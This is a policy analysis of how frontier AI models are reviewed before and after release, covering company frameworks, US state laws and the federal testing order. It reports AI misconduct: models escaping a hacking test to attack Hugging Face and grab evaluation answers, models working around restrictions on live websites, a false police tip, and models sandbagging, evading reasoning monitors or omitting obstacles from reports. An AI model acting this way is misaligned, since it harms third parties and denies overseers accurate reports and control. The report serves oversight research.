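If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over a delay of *t* months. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/4.7), or about 1.16, during a 30-day review. If the best models can do ten-hour tasks when the review starts, the best models at the end can do tasks of about 11.6 hours. The table shows the growth over this and other delays, using AISI's current estimate, its older one and the faster figure from METR's software tasks.

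| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days (SecureBio's review) | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 30 days (access period in the US voluntary programme) | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| 5 months (building Zero Energy) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 months (EU duties in force before the power to enforce them) | 8.0 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

At any of these speeds, models advance far more during a year's wait for enforcement than during a month's review. The review delays in the table also don't add up across models, because developers keep working on the next model while testers examine the current one. A permanent 30-day review would keep released models about 14% behind where they could have been, whereas a year without a rule leaves every model released that year uncovered.

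Test builders can use the same calculation to decide how hard to make a test. If a test takes five months to build and should stay useful for another year, its tasks need to be about 12 times as long as those today's best models can complete. A test that is only slightly too hard for current models will be out of date by the time it is finished.

These factors describe task length, not how dangerous a model is. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Small errors in the doubling time also matter more over long delays. If the 4-month doubling time is off by 10%, the factor for a 30-day review stays between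 1.17 and 1.21, but the factor for a one-year delay ranges from 6.6 to 10.

Progress may have sped up since AISI made its estimate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If hacking ability also began to double twice as fast, it would grow by a factor of about 1.3 during a 30-day review and about 34 during a year's delay. That is a big assumption, since METR was measuring general capability at one company.

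Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models do in practice. At an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. This is good evidence about research and office work, where tasks are messy and success is hard to define. It applies less well to hacking, because a model can check for itself whether an attack has worked. Even if hacking ability doubled only every 8 months, a year's delay would still be far worse than a month's.

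### Hazards before release

A model can cause harm before customers get it, so a security review timed for the launch can come too late. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and pre-release review depends on tests of this kind. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

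The Next Web says the models were trying to steal the hidden answers to the evaluation. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

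Anthropic reported less serious incidents on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

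In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The small model had been on sale since October 2025, so it had passed its release checks long before. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Both companies' incidents happened at a stage that a check at launch would not have covered. Developers have begun to report on this stage. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. But OpenAI published the card on the day of release, too late for outsiders to influence how the company's own staff had used the model before then.

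### Hazards after release

A released model can become more capable without a new name, as Mythos Preview did with its later checkpoint. Safeguards can also weaken. GPT-6.2 Astra was barely more capable in biology than its predecessor, yet the first version SecureBio tested no longer refused something the older model had refused. A rule that required new tests only after a large gain in capability would not have caught this change.

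Users may find ways to get more out of a model even if the developer changes nothing. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, limited to 2 million tokens, could do 3.1-hour hacking tasks half the time. When the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The increase of about 3.4 times equals roughly ten months of progress at the study's doubling time. A release decision based on the first figure would have far underestimated what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do.

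Attackers also find jailbreaks that testers missed. The US government ordered Fable 5 offline three days after its launch over a claimed jailbreak, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

### Staged release and monitoring as an alternative

No test before launch can catch all of this, so some developers put more effort into controlling access afterwards. On 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and has extended its monitoring of those users. Such measures let the company respond to what people actually try, which testers can only guess at, and the company can tighten them within hours.

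A long review may also harm defenders. AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in earlier measurements. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards. If defenders wait an extra month for a new closed model, they lose between a seventh and a quarter of their time to prepare. CEPS makes a similar case for giving defenders early access, but points out that the first recipients of Mythos were companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Smaller organisations gain much less from the head start.

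For models that run on a developer's own computers, this is a strong argument against making every review several months long. The argument holds only if the developer can withdraw access and notices trouble quickly. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, and Anthropic's two-month delay over the Philadelphia tip shows that even a company watching its own tests can be slow to notice trouble.

Staged release also creates a testing problem. The trusted organisations that get a model first may get it with some filters switched off because their work requires it. Safety then depends on the model's own refusals, where SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone has to test that less protected version before the first partner receives it, even if the public launch is months away.

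## How developers decide on release, and what US states make them publish

In the United States, the company that builds a model normally decides whether to release it. It follows its own policy, called a safety framework, which lists the abilities that trigger precautions. At release, the company usually publishes a system card describing its tests and safeguards. California has required large developers to publish this kind of information since 1 January 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later. Neither law requires the state to test the models itself.

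### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

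The decision then takes five steps:

1. The model takes automated tests. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.
2. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can place the model above or below the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert attacks or laboratory studies.
3. If the model is above the threshold, staff write a second report on how it could still cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
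4. The panel recommends release, more testing or tighter conditions.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee.

A high score therefore doesn't block a release. A very dangerous model can go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework sets no numerical threshold for this, so two honest panels could read the same reports and disagree.

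Besides new launches, the framework covers powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use, updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, and changes such as releasing a model's weights. Precautions for a Critical model must start during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. The clause reasonably addresses the worry that caution by one company achieves little, but it also means the least careful developer can influence how careful the others are.

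### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, along with Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic 2026, change log), which is a much weaker commitment than a duty to pause.

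Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework built around "critical capability levels", whose third version dates from September 2025. The three companies' policies differ most on hacking:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises new kinds of attack | No formal threshold as of early February 2026 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
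| Known biological weapons | High: meaningfully helps a novice with basic relevant training to make one | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use one | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| New biological weapons | Critical: helps an expert develop one, or completes the engineering work without people | Has a separate threshold, revised in May 2026 | No separate threshold |
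| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Company executives, who must brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly | A corporate governance body, which reviews the safety case |
| Outside testing | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available | Outside review of some Risk Reports | When Google considers it appropriate |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both concerned that a model could help a novice make a known weapon, but OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed over several releases. Google instead uses a forecast of harm, which is closer to what matters but harder to test.

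Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the risk of hacking, but the company said in the model's system card that its policy had not required this. The decision was good, but the policy would have allowed a different management to release the model. Anthropic's log of amendments to the policy up to May 2026 records no new threshold for hacking.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, which is a stronger power than a right to hire consultants. But reviewers may read the report without ever testing the model, and a report covering all deployed models can come after some of them are already on sale. None of the three frameworks requires outside testing before every release.

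### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule in the summer of 2026. In July it rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking but not Critical because, OpenAI said, the model could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets alone. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

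By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. In assessments led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. On the rebuilt ExploitBench, which used 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also exploited two previously unknown flaws.

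OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Its safeguards covered two dangers, a customer misusing the model and the model acting on its own:

- **During development,** OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its checkpoints, monitored everything it did, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.
- **For ordinary customers,** the model refused more hacking requests, and a monitor could stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its authority.
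- **For defenders,** OpenAI opened the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The company added a specialist model for vetted defenders in November, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. It held back certain large training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt depends on when OpenAI considered its new safeguards "specified", which outsiders cannot determine.

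OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, 11 days after the warning, so it had to work out what a Critical model required while preparing to sell one.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour was mixed. OpenAI used traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than Sol's. Astra could also underperform without being noticed when testers told it to. This was a significant weakness because monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified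 the release, although the weakness appeared mainly when OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors.

### Shelving one Astra and releasing the next

Later that September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

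This is the best evidence so far that a company's own review can stop a launch. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and it gave up a flagship release by doing so. The decision applied to one model rather than the whole line. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether it respected warnings and avoided the Hugging Face trap.

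GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI had shelved its predecessor over alignment. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking and High for biology, and it was the company's first public model to reach High for speeding up AI research. Releasing Astra but not its predecessor is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which treats dangerous abilities as something safeguards can contain. Those safeguards are less reliable when a model doesn't stay within its instructions.

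The newer model had problems too. It was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often failed to mention obstacles it had met. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading and the challenge harder over time. That may well be right, but it can't be determined from the scores. The scores do show that OpenAI was willing to accept a model that was roughly on par with the previous one, with some repairs.

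OpenAI has said little about how bad GPT-6.1 Astra's results were or what score would have been good enough, so it is hard to judge how consistently the company applies its standards. On 28 September, the day Reuters reported the shelving, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for such cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

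### Should developers judge their own models?

Developers have a strong practical argument for doing the review themselves. They know how they trained the model, can test it at every stage and can repair it if it fails a test. OpenAI's staff found Astra's hacking ability before any customer could use the model, and went public within a day of concluding that they could not rule out Critical. An outsider who arrived two weeks before launch would have found any of this harder.

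Developers know their models well, but they may not be impartial about them. The company that will earn money from a release also picks the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and can then amend the policy. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It disclosed this, argued that the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial and the explanation sensible, but Anthropic itself changed the deadline it had missed.

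The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. By February 2026 the company also conceded that it needed more subjective judgement than it would like to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, which makes it more important who decides.

Companies have started to bring in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company. The assessors get a secure on-site environment and can talk to employees, and the pilot has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They can learn much more this way than from a finished system card. But OpenAI invited them, and they have no power to stop a release.

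OpenAI no longer argues that testing by companies is enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. It is probably best for developers to do most of the testing and for someone with no stake in the launch to check the tests that the release decision depends on.

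### How the published frameworks compare

Comparative studies find that the frameworks have similar outlines but are vague about decisions that would be expensive for the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the shared parts, including commitments to draw out a model's full abilities, to test at stated times, and to stop development if dangerous abilities emerge before the right protections are in place. METR also stresses that each company takes its own approach, so commitments under the same heading may be quite different.

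*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified acceptable risk or specified exactly when the company would pause.

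The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. The institute has strong views, and the grades depend heavily on the choice of indicators, but most other assessments put the same few companies ahead.

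Both studies predate the 2026 rewrites, and a framework's score cannot show whether the company follows it. No one could have predicted from a score of OpenAI's 2025 framework that the company would shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Reporting is easier to check, and in 2025 it was often late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. When a card is late, customers cannot use it to decide whether to adopt the model at launch, and outsiders cannot use it to object before release.

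### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act relies on developers publishing information, whereas SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed a year earlier, would have required them to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

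The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the risks of internal use. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

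A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part. The deadline fixes the problem of late cards, at least for models above the computing threshold. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and they can wait until launch day to publish.

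California's legal definition of catastrophe is much broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under state law while falling far short of OpenAI's threshold. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, if the incident involves weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

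Partly for this reason, OpenAI has a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it also uses for the EU's Code of Practice. The document covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but this penalty may not apply to promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

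### Incidents, and New York's version

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, but the duty to send them is one of the few legal duties in the United States that apply to a model before its release.

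The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The last category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack does not fit this definition well, because no injuries were reported and the agents escaped during a hacking test. California could argue that the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, but a company's lawyers could readily dispute this.

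The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
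|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Above 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Published | Framework, and a report by the time of release | Much the same |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
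| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State approval before release | No | No |

Neither law prescribes a test or pass mark. A company must carry out any test it promises in its framework, but it decides what to promise, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less. The penalties are also small. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

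The laws are still useful. They make it illegal to publish materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California protects employees who report serious dangers. Most importantly, an attorney general can now go to court to enforce a framework that a company could once ignore without legal consequences.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Developers and the Trump administration have argued that 50 sets of state rules would be unworkable. Congress could replace them with a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill.

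President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that put undue burdens on AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. To win in court, the Justice Department would need to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

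The argument for pre-emption is harder to make while SB 53 has so little federal law to conflict with. Forrest (2026) pointed out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that at the end of June 2026 the United States had executive orders and export-control directives but no overarching federal regulations for AI models. Pre-emption without a federal replacement would remove the duty to publish and leave release decisions to policies that developers can rewrite at will.

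## The US government's voluntary testing programme

The US federal government asks developers to submit their strongest models for testing but does not require them to. Since 2024, a unit of the Commerce Department has examined models under agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second scheme for models with strong hacking abilities and gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency. The White House published the order but not the rules that officials wrote to carry it out.

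### CAISI and its agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it depends on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

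The agreements cover testing before and after release, sometimes on models with reduced safeguards. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, a post on a small news site, cites NIST for a total of more than 40 evaluations by May. The original agreements did not provide for publishing results, so outsiders cannot tell how often a test led a company to change a model.

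In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials to ask about the reported pause (*CAISI Letter*, Sen. Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI should publish where possible because its research helps American developers of models and benchmarks.

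NIST has since listed CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, so any pause either ended or did not cover everything. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, so CAISI could test it without the company's help. Publishing an assessment of a Chinese model is also less likely to upset an American company that has volunteered a model for testing.

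CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after taking the job. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. By then CAISI had played only a minor part in the summer's two biggest decisions, the export controls on Anthropic's models and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence.

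### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with new models. It assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The three bodies must consult several other officials, including NIST's director, so the government's civilian AI testers have only an indirect, advisory role.

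The three agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order names no other hazard, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it also exceeded the cyber threshold.

The wording leaves unclear who decides whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. The agencies are to "determine the threshold", and the NSA's director is to make "such a determination" in consultation with others. Read strictly, this gives the director authority only to set the threshold. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reads the clause as also giving the director the decision on each model. This is probably right in practice, since few people outside the NSA will know the threshold. The firm also points out that developers may not know in advance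 whether their own models exceed it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early

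The order links early access to the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, where companies and agencies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

Under one clause, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a new law or an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke. The clause limits only Section 3, and the order's general provisions leave every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one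 of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. Another standard provision gives companies no enforceable rights under the order, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government has access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and general release comes later. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does so, while Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) refers simply to the period before models "are released".

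If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 March and the review takes the full 30 days, the first trusted partners get the model on 31 March. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model in mid-April, in the summer or never.

The order's timing has a safety advantage because officials can test the less protected version that partners may receive. But the order does not make clear what happens if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once.

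Thirty days is the maximum. A leaked earlier draft of the order allowed 90, according to a commentary reproduced in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commentary describes the cut as a very small concession and the order as otherwise almost identical to the draft.

### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, staff went through the framework with a larger group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement, although one person familiar with the meeting said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

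The public knows the contents only through people who were briefed. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- The framework leaves out open models and expressly does not restrict them after release.
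- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

The exclusion of open models is the most surprising item. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported it separately, so it is probably accurate. The order does not require this exclusion. Axios had reported before the deadline that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the same treatment for all highly capable models, open or closed. Both companies sell closed models, so they had a commercial interest in that position, but they were right on safety because nobody can recall an open model after its release. A voluntary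 American scheme was unlikely to attract many Chinese developers, but it could have covered American developers of open models.

The limit on employees' access goes further than most review schemes, which don't cover internal use. But it applies only during the review, and companies submit a model when it is nearly finished, so staff may already have used it for weeks. Testing a near-final version shows more accurately how the released model's safeguards will work, but it leaves less time to fix them.

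### The fight over disclosure

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers expected the White House to publish the framework. A White House official told Axios that something being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, filed a freedom-of-information request on 7 August and sued four parts of the government on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress. A week later, more than 25 organisations wrote to the White House asking for the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public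 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. According to Semafor, the letter called sharing the review's parameters a "fundamental responsibility" of government.

The government handed over 132 pages of records in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused on 30 October to release any of them, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

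The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which is informative in its own right. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists its contents:

| Records | Pages | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
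| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The first messages clearing partners went out five weeks before officials finished the framework, so the government was applying a process it had not yet written down. The government said it drew the lists of partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. It seems that developers propose customers and officials clear them, which would give the government more control over early access than the order's references to collaboration suggest.

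The index is also odd because the government cited the draft order as its record on legal authority for the framework, although a draft cannot confer legal authority. Its use of the national-security exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. The documents Bot Mutiny examined in early November show no court ruling on the refusal.

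### How much of the scheme is secret

The five questions used for other regimes get only partial answers here:

| Question | Best available answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models above a hacking threshold, reportedly only closed ones | Threshold secret; the exclusion of open models known only from press reports |
| Hazards | Hacking | Public, but the tests are secret |
| Stage | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, reportedly on a near-final version | Period public; the rest known only from press reports |
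| Tester | Officials from several agencies, using a benchmark the NSA oversees | Individual reviewers and full terms of access secret |
| Bad result | The order attaches no consequence | Any consequence in the framework is secret |

The consequences of a poor result matter most to a company planning a launch, but the order does not specify whether one would lead to a quiet conversation, a smaller group of partners or a request to delay. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results.

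### Secrecy and voluntariness

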